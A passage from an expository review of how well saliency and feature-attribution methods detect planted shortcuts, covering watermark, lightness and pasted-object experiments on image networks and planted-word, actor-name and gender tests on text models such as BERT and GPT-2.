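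|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.071 | 4.7 | 99.5% | 0.088 | 5.8 | 99.4% |
| Guided Backprop | 0.024 | 1.9 | 79.9% | 0.051 | 6.7 | 97.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.046 | 2.6 | 88.8% | 0.048 | 2.5 | 87.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 2.9 | 91.0% | 0.320 | 3.8 | 80.4% |
| CEBP | 0.268 | 11.7 | 79.7% | 0.231 | 8.7 | 71.7% |

Grad-CAM again has the highest MCS, but Li and colleagues call the comparison unfair because Grad-CAM's scores are larger in general. Doubling all of a method's scores would double its MCS without making its maps any more accurate. When the scores are compared by ratio, Gradient distinguishes the two networks better than Grad-CAM does.

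Ratios can become very large when the importance in the scene network is close to zero. Li and colleagues instead compared the share of total importance that falls on the object in each network. Grad-CAM came last on this measure for ResNet-50 and second for VGG16. They attribute the difference to resolution, because Grad-CAM's map has only 7 × 7 cells in ResNet-50, compared with 14 × 14 in VGG16, and large cells spill over the edges of the object.

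TCAV's good result also needs qualifying. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, reused the composite images to test concept explanations. A relevant concept should have a TCAV score of 1, and an irrelevant one should score about 0.5, because a step towards it should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it. The ideal MCS is therefore 0.5. But when they resampled the example images that define a concept, the scores of irrelevant concepts varied between 0 and 1. For the dog, in the last layer of a ResNet-50, the median MCS was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0 to 1. An MCS of 1 is too high, because it means that TCAV scores the dog as consistent evidence against the scene. Yang and Kim's own baseline showed a similar problem, since random directions in place of the dog produced a difference of −0.3 between the two networks.

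### Must a network use an object that tracks the label?

Zhou and colleagues raise another objection, about networks whose scene labels are correlated with the object. Yang and Kim expect the dog to be important when it appears in only a few scene classes. But a network that can recognise a bamboo forest from the bamboo doesn't need the dog, and a method that gives the dog little importance would then be right.

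The networks with dogs in most scene classes seem to have behaved this way. If nine classes always have a dog and one never does, a missing dog identifies the tenth class. A network that relied on this clue would misclassify bamboo forests when the dog was removed, but the networks' accuracy on them hardly fell. Even when only bamboo forests had dogs, the network recognised 78% of them without one.

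The objection affects only the graded version of MCS. In the main comparison and in IDR, the object is equally common in all scenes, so nobody expects the scene network to use it. IIR does not depend on the labels. The graded test is partly defensible because Yang and Kim compare the methods with the measured fall in accuracy, not with the correlation itself. The fall shows that some networks used the dog, but not how much the dog mattered in pictures they would have classified correctly without it.

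Zhou and colleagues' point about outlines affects the main comparison. The object network might recognise the dog from the pixels just outside it, and a correct map that highlighted those pixels would get a lower MCS. IDR avoids this problem because the outline gives no information about the scene.

*From Pixels to Perception* (2025) still uses BAM on the assumption that only the object or the scene is predictive. Its method, which selects parts of each image and classifies from those alone, scored 88% for locating the object and 99% for locating the scene. The 88% is more impressive because the scene takes up most of the picture, so randomly chosen pixels would usually land on it.

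### Does failing an easy test predict failing a harder one?

The pasted objects are large and their role is simple, so BAM is much easier than most real uses of explanation methods. If methods that fail on BAM were also likely to fail in harder settings, researchers could use it to rule them out with little effort.

Guided Backprop's results give this idea some support. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check, which replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and tests whether the maps change. Guided Backprop kept highlighting edges in that check and again in BAM, which Yang and Kim consider the harder test.

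But a method can also fail an easy test because of the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) repeated the random-weight check on their own simple tasks and found that some of the reported failures may have been artefacts of the original tasks. For example, if a picture shows one object on a plain background, a correct map and a simple edge map will both highlight the object, so the map may hardly change when the weights do. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes more broadly that a failed check reflects a particular combination of method, network and task. BAM is less vulnerable to the plain-background problem because both the object and the scene have edges and both networks are trained.

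Difficulty also depends on the method and the network. BAM's large objects suit Grad-CAM's coarse maps, whereas *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* includes very small shapes to challenge such maps. In Li and colleagues' results, Guided Backprop gave the object only 1.9 times as much importance in the object network as in the scene network for ResNet-50, but 6.7 times as much for VGG16. Rejecting Guided Backprop because of the ResNet-50 result would have meant misjudging how it performs on VGG16 with the same images. Failing BAM is a good reason to test a method on one's own type of network before trusting it, but it is weak evidence about how that test will turn out.

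## Does an image explanation treat an informative watermark differently from an uninformative one?

In Yang and Kim's main comparison, a pasted object either determined the label or was unrelated to it. Real artefacts often fall in between, like the watermark that appeared on only a fifth of the horse photographs. In February 2026, Clark and colleagues tested such a partial shortcut using a translucent watermark on images of cats and dogs. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in every kind of network, but only slightly more when it had helped to predict the label than when it had been equally common on both animals.

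The photographs measured 128 × 128 pixels. The watermark, a Q-shaped logo with some text, covered 12% of the pixels and made them lighter. Clark and colleagues ran the experiment once with the watermark at the top centre of the image and once with it at random positions. Each time, they trained small convolutional networks on the three versions of the data described earlier, in which the watermark is more common on dogs (80/20), equally common on both animals (50/50) or absent.

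### The 80/20 networks rely on the watermark

Clark and colleagues tested every network on all three versions. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages for watermarks at random positions:

| Training data | Tested on 80/20 data | Tested on 50/50 data | Tested without watermarks |
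|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.918 | 0.793 | 0.869 |
| 50/50 | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.888 |
| No watermarks | 0.836 | 0.850 | 0.897 |

The 80/20 networks do much worse when the watermark is no longer more common on dogs, so they must be using it. They do somewhat better when no image has a watermark, because the missing mark lowers every animal's "dog" score and the networks can still rank the animals by their appearance. The 50/50 data are harder because only the cat has the watermark in one cat-dog pair out of four, compared with one in 25 in the 80/20 data.

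The table also shows roughly how strongly the networks rely on the watermark. If they rank pairs equally well when both animals have the watermark and when neither does, the first row implies that they rank 97% of pairs correctly when only the dog has it, and 46% when only the cat does. A watermark on only the cat roughly cancels out everything else the networks have learned about cats and dogs. A good explanation of these networks should therefore give the watermark a lot of importance.

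### How much importance falls on the watermark

Clark and colleagues define the relative importance on the watermark (RIW) as the average importance of a watermark pixel divided by the average importance of a pixel anywhere in the image:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

Here W is the set of watermark pixels, D is the number of pixels in the image, and aᵢ is the absolute importance of pixel i, averaged over red, green and blue. An RIW of 1 means the region is no more important than the rest of the image. Since the watermark covers 12% of the image, an RIW of 2 means it receives 24% of the total importance. The researchers computed RIW over the same pixels whether or not the watermark was there.

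The researchers tested Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two variants of LRP, all with default settings. Deconvolution passes a signal back from the output to the pixels and discards negative values at each layer. LRP-ε stays close to LRP's basic rule, while LRP-αβ separates positive from negative contributions and gives the positive ones twice the weight.

Four of their five hypotheses are the reasons for a high score described earlier, which they call informativeness, suppression, novelty and salience (high brightness or contrast). Informativeness predicts the highest RIW in the 80/20 networks, and novelty predicts it in the networks trained without watermarks. If salience is enough, RIW should be high in all the networks. The fifth is that some other property the experiment did not control is responsible.

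The next table shows the average RIW for watermarks at the top centre, with cats and dogs combined. The last two rows treat as "explanations" the output of an edge filter and the image itself, with each pixel's brightness taken as its importance. Neither involves a network, so their values are the same for all three versions.

| Method | 80/20, with mark | 80/20, without | 50/50, with mark | 50/50, without | No-watermark training, with mark | No-watermark training, without |
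|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.05 | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.11 | 1.68 | 1.04 | 2.38 | 1.19 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 1.04 | 2.32 | 1.18 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.16 | 1.71 | 1.07 | 2.25 | 1.20 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.01 | 1.70 | 0.98 | 3.03 | 1.14 |
| Edge filter | 1.69 | 1.06 | 1.69 | 1.06 | 1.69 | 1.06 |
| Raw image | 1.40 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 0.98 |

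RIW is about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, regardless of the networks' training data. Depending on the method and the networks compared, the presence of the watermark explains 42% to 72% of the variance in RIW. The difference between 80/20 and 50/50 training explains only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience is the main reason for the high scores.

The results for images without the watermark also count against the idea that informativeness matters most. If it did, then in the 80/20 networks with a fixed watermark position, the empty space where the watermark would be should also score high. When the position varies, the evidence of absence is spread over the whole image. The gap between marked and unmarked images should therefore be smaller for the fixed position, but the researchers found similar results for both.

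### Is the effect of informativeness really so small?

All five methods gave the watermark more importance in the 80/20 networks than in the 50/50 networks. The difference was statistically significant, so the maps contain some information about what the networks learned.

The figure of 2% to 3% understates this effect because it comes from an analysis that pools images with and without the watermark. RIW differs so much between these two groups that any other influence explains only a small share of the total variance. Among watermarked images alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that the difference between 80/20 and 50/50 training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variance, with the highest share for LRP-αβ. That share is not negligible, but it is still too small to diagnose a network from a single map.

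Novelty matters more than informativeness. With Integrated Gradients, adding the watermark raises RIW from 1.04 to 1.68 in the 50/50 networks, where the mark is familiar and uninformative. Making the mark informative adds another 0.17, while making it unfamiliar adds 0.70. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out either hypothesis, and judging by their figures, novelty can matter about as much as salience.

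The strong effect of novelty also weakens the case against suppression. If the networks had learned to suppress the watermark, RIW should have been higher after 50/50 training than after training without watermarks, and the researchers found the opposite. But the watermark was new only to the networks trained without it. The comparison therefore shows that novelty had a larger effect than any suppression, but it doesn't rule out suppression.

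### Inverting the colours reverses some of the maps

The watermark is bright and full of sharp edges. To find out which property mattered, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest. This changed only the numbers representing the pictures. The networks learned equally well with the new encoding. The 80/20 networks had an AUROC of 0.92 on 80/20 data and 0.78 on 50/50 data, so they still relied on the watermark.

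The edge filter gives the same result under both encodings because it compares each pixel with its four neighbours, and the size of the difference doesn't depend on which end of the scale is light. But the raw image now gives the watermark less importance, because light pixels have low values.

With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, as with the raw image, adding the watermark now lowered RIW in all three kinds of network. With Integrated Gradients, it also lowered RIW in the 80/20 and 50/50 networks but made no visible difference in those trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ behaved more like the edge filter and still gave the watermark more importance, even in networks trained without it.

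The reversal happens because these methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply it by the difference between the pixel and a baseline, which was zero here. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that the basic LRP rule also amounts to multiplying the gradient by the pixel value in many common networks. LRP-ε differs from the basic rule only by a small term that prevents division by numbers close to zero.

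Suppose a network's output is the brightness of one pixel, and the watermark raises that brightness from 0.40 to 0.88. The gradient is 1, so the pixel's importance also rises from 0.40 to 0.88. With inverted encoding, the pixel's value falls from 0.60 to 0.12. The gradient is now −1, so the absolute importance falls from 0.60 to 0.12. The watermark raises the output by 0.48 in both cases, but the pixel's importance rises in one map and falls in the other.

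Three methods made a real shortcut look less important because of an arbitrary choice of pixel encoding, which is a serious problem in practice. The default baseline of zero was partly responsible. Zero means black in the standard encoding and white in the inverted one, so Integrated Gradients compared the image with a black picture in one case and a white picture in the other. If Clark and colleagues had kept the baseline black by setting it to 1 in the inverted encoding, Integrated Gradients would have produced exactly the same map for an equivalent network. They deliberately used the defaults because they wanted to test explanation methods as people commonly use them.

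### Light and dark as shortcuts

The researchers also tested a shortcut that affects the whole image. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and represented each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. In the baseline version, all pictures had a similar, middling distribution of lightness.

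The networks came to depend heavily on this shortcut. Those trained on the confounded version had an AUROC of 0.97 on the same kind of data but only 0.64 on balanced data. To measure how much importance a map gave to lightness, Clark and colleagues compared that channel with the average of all three:

$$\text{RIL} = \frac{\sum_i |a_i^{L}|}{\frac{1}{3}\sum_i \left(|a_i^{H}| + |a_i^{L}| + |a_i^{S}|\right)}$$

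A value of 1 means that lightness is as important as the average channel, and 3 means that it receives all the importance.

Darkening and lightening were equally common and equally useful for predicting the label. If the maps tracked informativeness, both changes should have made lightness more important in the confounded networks. But in all three kinds of network, lightening raised the RIL and darkening lowered it with four of the five methods. Multiplying by pixel values would be expected to cause this in Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, so the lightness study probably confirms the problem with the zero baseline more than it reveals a new one.

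Deconvolution was the only method that didn't follow brightness. In the balanced and baseline networks, changing the lightness of a picture made no noticeable difference to its RIL. In the confounded networks, both darkening and lightening raised it slightly. Clark and colleagues regard this pattern as the desired behaviour. LRP-αβ followed brightness like the other three methods, although it hadn't done so when the researchers inverted the colours. Its results for dark and light pictures also differed more in the confounded networks than in the others, so its maps depended partly on what the networks had learned.

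### Why some maps follow edges

Deconvolution's success with lightness is surprising because *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that Deconvolution and Guided Backprop partly reconstruct the input image instead of highlighting the pixels that matter for a class. Such reconstruction would explain why the watermark's edges remain visible in Deconvolution maps regardless of the encoding.

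For LRP-αβ, the likely reason is that its maps depend little on the network's later layers. Sixt and colleagues studied LRP rules that pass back only positive amounts of importance. For example, in a network with two units in each layer, each unit might pass two thirds of its importance to the unit directly before it and one third to that unit's neighbour. If all the importance starts at the "cat" unit, the split is 67/33 after one layer, 56/44 after two and 51/49 after four. If it starts at the "dog" unit, the split after four layers is 49/51, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" are almost identical even though the network can tell the two animals apart.

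LRP-αβ can also pass back negative amounts, so the proof does not cover it. But Sixt and colleagues found the same tendency in experiments on VGG16, ResNet-50 and a small network, using the settings that Clark and colleagues later used. For most of the modified backpropagation methods they examined, including LRP-αβ, Deconvolution and Guided Backprop, the maps hardly depended on the later layers, and only DeepLIFT passed their tests.

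This matters for the watermark because a network may detect a mark in its early layers and discard that information later. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, observed this in VGG16 networks that classify skin lesions. They trained one network on pictures without an added dark microscope border and another with the border added to 40% of the melanomas, then measured how much of each layer's activity the border explained. Both networks represented the border in their early layers, but the one trained without it filtered it out before the last few layers, while the other carried it through to the output. A map that depends mainly on the early layers would miss this difference.

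However, early layers also change during training, so such a map can still contain some information about what a network learned. In the watermark experiment, LRP-αβ had the largest difference between the 80/20 and 50/50 networks. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) likewise argues that maps from such methods can identify regions whose removal affects the output, even though randomizing the weights hardly changes the maps.

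### Did the uninformative watermark affect the output?

As with the planted coughs and hospital tags, some of the apparent false alarms may reflect a real effect on the output. The accuracy table suggests that this happened in the networks trained without watermarks, whose AUROC fell from 0.897 on clean pictures to 0.850 when half of the pictures had the watermark.

The 50/50 networks provide better evidence of false positive attribution. Their AUROC was 0.888 on clean pictures and 0.878 when half had the watermark. A watermark that strongly favoured one class would have disrupted the ranking of cats and dogs much more. Yet the watermark's RIW was about 1.7 for four of the five methods.

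Even so, an RIW of 1.7 does not prove that the maps were wrong. As with the neutral dog pattern in Yang and Kim's test, parts of the watermark may push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, but RIW ignores direction and adds up both contributions. A suppressor could produce this cancellation, because the network has to use some pixels to cancel the effect of others.

Clark and colleagues measured accuracy and importance, but not how much the watermark changed the network's output for each photograph. They had every test photograph with and without the watermark, so they could have compared the network's outputs for the two versions. If the outputs hardly differed and the positive and negative importance didn't cancel out, the case for false positive attribution would be much stronger.

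The researchers also did not control how informative or salient the animals were. They acknowledge that a cat's face might receive as much importance as the watermark, or more. RIW compares the watermark with the average pixel, which is often part of a plain background, so a value of 2 doesn't mean the watermark is the most prominent part of the map. They argue that anyone inspecting the map would probably still consider the watermark relevant.

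### Would other networks and methods do better?

The watermark's correlation with the label was moderate. Predicting the label from the watermark alone would give an AUROC of 0.80 on the 80/20 data, while networks trained without watermarks reached 0.90 from the animals alone. This may explain why informativeness had a much smaller effect than in the experiments with pasted objects. With Integrated Gradients, the watermark was 1.1 times as important in the 80/20 networks as in the 50/50 networks, whereas the ratio was 2.6 for the pasted objects in Li and colleagues' ResNet-50s. Training on a range of correlations, as in Spurious-Motif, would show when informativeness starts to outweigh salience. Clark and colleagues suggest that future studies vary these factors systematically.

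They also used only one general type of network, with a few convolutional layers. They argue that this is a standard design for classifying images and that, without a theory of when attribution methods work, good results on another network would be little help to users. But results on other networks could still narrow the claim. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compared 17 kinds of map with a random one for networks that detect AI-generated images. An early comparison gave a negative result, but with a different detector, 12 of the 17 maps did better than the random one on pictures with local edits. The paper therefore attributes the earlier failure to the detector rather than to attribution methods in general.

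Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, which may be less sensitive to edges. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM maps of hands became nearly uniform when random weights replaced those of the network's last stage, whereas an edge detector would be expected to outline the hand. In the *Introduction to Computer Vision* demonstration with a white square on every car, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the empty corner in 92% of pictures without the square, compared with 56% for the pixel-level saliency map. Neither result shows how Grad-CAM would treat a visible watermark that was equally common in both classes.

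The watermark experiment seems to have had no direct replication or published reply by early December 2026. The closest later test is by Rane and colleagues, who applied their method to a network trained without the microscope border, using test pictures in which the border was associated with melanoma. Their method gave the border less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. When they trained networks with the border on more of the melanomas, up to 90%, its importance at the output rose to 43%. These results are much closer to what the informativeness hypothesis predicts, but the method works on named concepts, so the user must already suspect the border and have pictures labelled for it.

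### Conspicuous features make benchmarks too easy

If salience raises importance scores, a benchmark with a conspicuous planted feature will overestimate how well explanation methods work. Clark and colleagues give the example of artificial lesions added to medical images. A lesion brighter than the surrounding tissue may get a high importance score whether or not the network uses it, and the benchmark will count this as a success. The effect can be large. The edge filter, which doesn't use a network at all, gave watermark pixels 1.69 times the average importance, about the same as Integrated Gradients gave them in the 50/50 networks.

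The same bias can affect comparisons between settings of one method. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compares baselines for medical images, partly by how much of the importance falls outside the annotated region. A baseline of zero has an advantage when that region is bright and a disadvantage when it is dark, for reasons unrelated to what the network uses. A conspicuous feature can therefore lower a method's score as well as raise it.

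Clark and colleagues recommend planting features whose brightness and contrast match the rest of the image. This would remove the unfair advantage, but it would also exclude the bright tags and watermarks that people often want to detect. A benchmark can keep them if it includes a matched control feature that is equally conspicuous, because salience then raises both scores and only the difference between them counts.

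The same reasoning applies when people use maps to check a real network. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible artefact to explain images that contain it, for the class associated with it. This is a sensible way to look for reliance, but in the watermark experiment all three kinds of network would have appeared to confirm the suspicion. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* says that an importance score means little on its own, and suggests comparing it with the score for another part of the image or with the score from another version of the model. In its test with horses and zebras, the watermark's average score was 0.0135, which is 2.6 times the mane's score of 0.0051. But a bright watermark might also outscore a mane in a network that had learned nothing from the watermark. As with the hospital tag, a better comparison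 is with a second network, provided it was trained on images where the watermark appears equally often on both animals.

Some researchers still infer from the maps alone that a network relies on a watermark. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes an attempt to stop digit classifiers from using a watermark by retraining them on images without it. The paper reports accuracy on test images in which the watermark no longer predicts the digit, which is good evidence of what the networks use. But it also cites the watermark's presence in some of the new maps as evidence that the retrained networks still rely on it heavily. Given the results with cats and dogs, that inference needs a control network trained on images whose watermarks were unrelated to the digits.

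## Do explanation methods find planted shortcuts in text classifiers?

Feature attribution can find a planted shortcut in text almost every time, but a method that works for one type of classifier may fail on another. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) showed this with shortcuts of one or two words. They tested gradient methods and LIME, whereas Zhou and colleagues had tested attention weights and rationales on their CN and NC beer reviews.

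### Planting one word or two

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut at random places, and set each label according to the shortcut. Add these texts to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the original data and another of the same design on the mixed data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The model trained on mixed data should be right almost every time, and the other should do no better than chance.
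5. Explain the first model's outputs on these texts and check whether the shortcut words get the highest scores.

The planted words do not occur in the original data. Here are three invented examples with the nonsense words "zib", "wug" and "dax":

| Type | Rule | Edited review | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | "Zib" means negative, "wug" means positive | A dull *wug* and lifeless film | Positive |
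| Word in context | The same, but only if "dax" is also present | A *dax* warm and funny *zib* film | Negative |
| Ordered pair | Whichever of "zib" and "wug" comes first decides | A *wug* tired and clumsy *zib* film | Positive |

For the two-word shortcuts, the researchers also inserted only one of the words into some of the original texts without changing the label, so the model learns that the word doesn't predict the label by itself.

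The original reviews in the mixture also stop the model from answering "negative" by default, whereas the networks in the bird experiments could rely on a default answer. A sentiment model that recognised only "wug" would judge reviews containing "zib" by their content and get about half of them wrong.

Bastings and colleagues used single sentences from film reviews (SST2), full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, and BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text. Every model trained on mixed data was at least 99.7% accurate on texts with the shortcut, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. The results were similar when the shortcut always contradicted the text's original label, so the planted words overrode the rest of the text.

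### The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM

Bastings and colleagues measured precision on as many top-ranked words as the shortcut contains, so finding one word of a two-word shortcut gives 50%. These are averages over the three datasets:

| Model | Method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient (L2 norm) | 77% | 51% | 53% |
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 100% | 60% | 87% |
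| LSTM | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 100% | 78% | 86% |
| LSTM | LIME | 100% | 78% | 77% |
| BERT | Gradient (L2 norm) | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| BERT | Gradient × input | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 80% | 57% | 60% |
| BERT | LIME | 99% | 75% | 75% |

How well a method works also depends on the type of shortcut. Gradient × input worked perfectly for LSTMs when the shortcut was a single word, but its precision fell to 35% for words in context in the long IMDB reviews, so a test that planted only single words would be misleading. The plain gradient's scores of about 50% on the LSTM suggest that it often found one word of the pair and missed the other. In the Wikipedia comments, a reader would have to go through an average of 26 words in its ranking to see both parts of a word-in-context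 shortcut. A reader who stopped sooner might notice "zib" without learning that it matters only next to "dax".

Some of the largest differences came from how the researchers turned a gradient into a score. A language model represents each word as a vector of several hundred numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a vector. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers:

| | Word vector | Gradient | L2 norm (length of the gradient) | Mean of the gradient | Gradient × input |
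|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | (4, 3) | (3, −4) | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Word B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |

The L2 norm ranks A first, while the other two rank B first. The norm measures how strongly the output would respond if the word's vector moved in the most effective direction. Gradient × input estimates the effect of shrinking the vector to zero. The mean is harder to interpret because positive and negative entries cancel out. With BERT, using the mean instead of the norm reduced precision from nearly 100% to about 40%. Bastings and colleagues think Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-word shortcuts in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time because they used the mean.

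Integrated Gradients often did better when the baseline was BERT's "mask" token instead of the zero vector. Making the calculation more precise, by taking 1,000 steps between the baseline and the input instead of 100, rarely helped.

These results come from one training run per model, and attention weights in the beer reviews varied greatly between runs. The small differences in the table may therefore be due to chance. The test also scores explanations only for models that use the shortcut, on texts that contain all of it. It does not show whether a method would highlight a lone "zib" that has no effect, as some image methods did with hospital tags.

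### What do the methods highlight when there is nothing to find?

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated data with no useful features. Each sequence had 20 items, such as random full stops and commas, and a random label. They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on this data, and both performed at chance level, as expected. Over many sequences, an explanation method's highest score should fall on each of the 20 positions about equally often.

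The scores favoured certain positions in the text. The plain gradient was usually the most biased of the six methods tested. For full stops and commas in ModernBERT, the distance between the gradient's distribution of scores across positions and an even distribution was 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a strong preference for the start of the text. The distance for Integrated Gradients was 0.16.

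As with the apparent false alarms on images, some of this bias may accurately describe the models. But the methods' biases differed even though they were explaining the same models, so at least part of the bias must come from the methods. Two common removal tests did not reveal it. One test keeps only the top-ranked word, the other deletes it, and both measure how much the model's output changes. The changes were close to zero for every method because the models had learned nothing that the removal could disrupt.

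### Actor names in GPT-2

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) added the matched control that Bastings and colleagues lacked. They changed actors' names in IMDB reviews so that one name indicated a positive review and another a negative one, then trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The names were in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, but GPT-2 relied on them heavily. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor replaced the original one. Its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when the "positive" actor was used instead.

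The researchers compared the score each explanation method gave the "negative" actor's name with the score it gave a random name of the same length and gender in the same review. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients did. The researchers' own method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), did about as well as LIME at ranking shortcut names above random ones, but left a wider gap between the two scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold for flagging a shortcut.

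HTA uses the network's attention heads, which move information between word positions. It selects the heads whose output favours one label, then calculates how much of that evidence each head took from each word. Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points, but by 6 when the researchers switched off these heads, which is good evidence that the shortcut depended on them. But the researchers designed HTA after studying this shortcut, so its success may not extend to others. They also warn that HTA, like attention weights, could give a full stop a high score because the network has gathered information from earlier words there.

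### Planted evidence in larger language models

Larger language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, and researchers can plant the decisive evidence there. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In one task, an example such as "m m t m → t" fits both the rule "choose the third letter" and the rule "choose the odd one out". Only one example in the prompt, such as "r d r r → r", shows that the third letter is correct. A good explanation should give this example the highest score.

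The length of the gradient usually identified the decisive example better than Integrated Gradients, as it had with BERT. But gradient methods tended to get worse as models grew. Asking the model which example had helped most worked better in larger models but worse when the prompt contained more examples.

The best method overall was to erase each example in turn and measure the effect on the answer. Even so, with ten examples in the prompt, erasure identified the decisive one in Gemma-2-2B only 56% of the time on the letter task. Ye and colleagues found that this model chose by position if it had no decisive example. It then answered 98% of questions correctly when position was the right rule, and 0.5% when it was not. Each rule was correct for half of the questions. If erasure always succeeded when the default rule was wrong and guessed when it was right, its expected score would be

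$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 55\%$$

That is almost exactly the observed figure. Erasure seems to have missed the planted example mainly when the model could make the same prediction without it. Ye and colleagues treat this as a limitation of erasure, but it could equally be a fault in the ground truth, which always counts the planted example as responsible for the prediction.

More recent tests also found that distracting text makes attribution methods less accurate. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), gradient and attention methods failed to isolate the words that determined a language model's output when the input contained distractors, while the paper's own method did better. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) studied a related problem, tracing a model's answer to a training document. It trained models on fictitious facts so that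 the correct documents were known, and found that similar wording in other documents made the methods less accurate. Changing how the gradients were computed and counting only each document's highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

### GECOBench: the same sentence in three genders

Models like BERT already associate words with each other before they see a controlled dataset. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *GECOBench*, investigated whether these associations affect explanations. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. BERT had to identify the version. There are two datasets, as this invented sentence shows:

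| Version | Only the subject changes | All gendered words change |
|---|---|---|
| Female | *She* thanks *her* brother | *She* thanks *her* *sister* |
| Male | *He* thanks *his* brother | *He* thanks *his* *brother* |
| Non-binary | *They* thank *their* brother | *They* thank *their* *sibling* |

A word like "kitchen" occurs equally often in all three versions, so it cannot help predict the label. In the subject-only dataset, "brother" cannot help predict the label either, and it works as a matched control feature.

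The researchers measured the share of importance that fell on the changed words. They compared five ways of training a classifier, which differed in whether they updated BERT's word vectors (the embeddings) and its attention layers:

| Model | Embeddings | Attention layers | Accuracy, all gendered words | Accuracy, subject only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-C | Unchanged | Unchanged | 98.7% | 90.2% |
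| BERT-CE | Trained from scratch | Unchanged | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT-CEf | Adjusted | Unchanged | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT-CEfAf | Adjusted | Adjusted | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Small attention model | Trained from scratch | Trained from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

Integrated Gradients did best across the BERT models. On the subject-only dataset, most methods assigned less than a quarter of the importance to the changed words. When all gendered words differed, explanations were better for the two BERT models with new or adjusted embeddings but unchanged attention layers than for BERT-C or BERT-CEfAf. They were much better for the small model, which had not been pretrained on other text. Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender bias that makes explanations worse.

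The results show that explanation quality can change while accuracy stays almost the same, but they do not prove that gender bias is the reason. BERT-CEfAf also had adjusted embeddings, but its explanations were worse than BERT-CEf's. The small model has only one attention layer, so it may be easier to explain. If BERT-C associates "kitchen" with women, highlighting the word may not be a mistake. Replacing "kitchen" with a neutral word and measuring the change in the model's output would show whether the model is biased or the explanation is wrong.

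Integrated Gradients may have done better here than in the tests by Bastings and colleagues partly because the measures differ. If "she" gets 20% of the importance and eight other words get 10% each, "she" ranks first, so precision is 100%, but the share of importance on the correct word is only 20%.

### UNMASK tests shortcuts that nobody planted

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated way to find possible shortcuts in existing datasets and test whether a model uses them. A language model, GPT-4o, reads training examples and proposes patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", written as short programs. The method uses statistical tests to keep the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct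 label.

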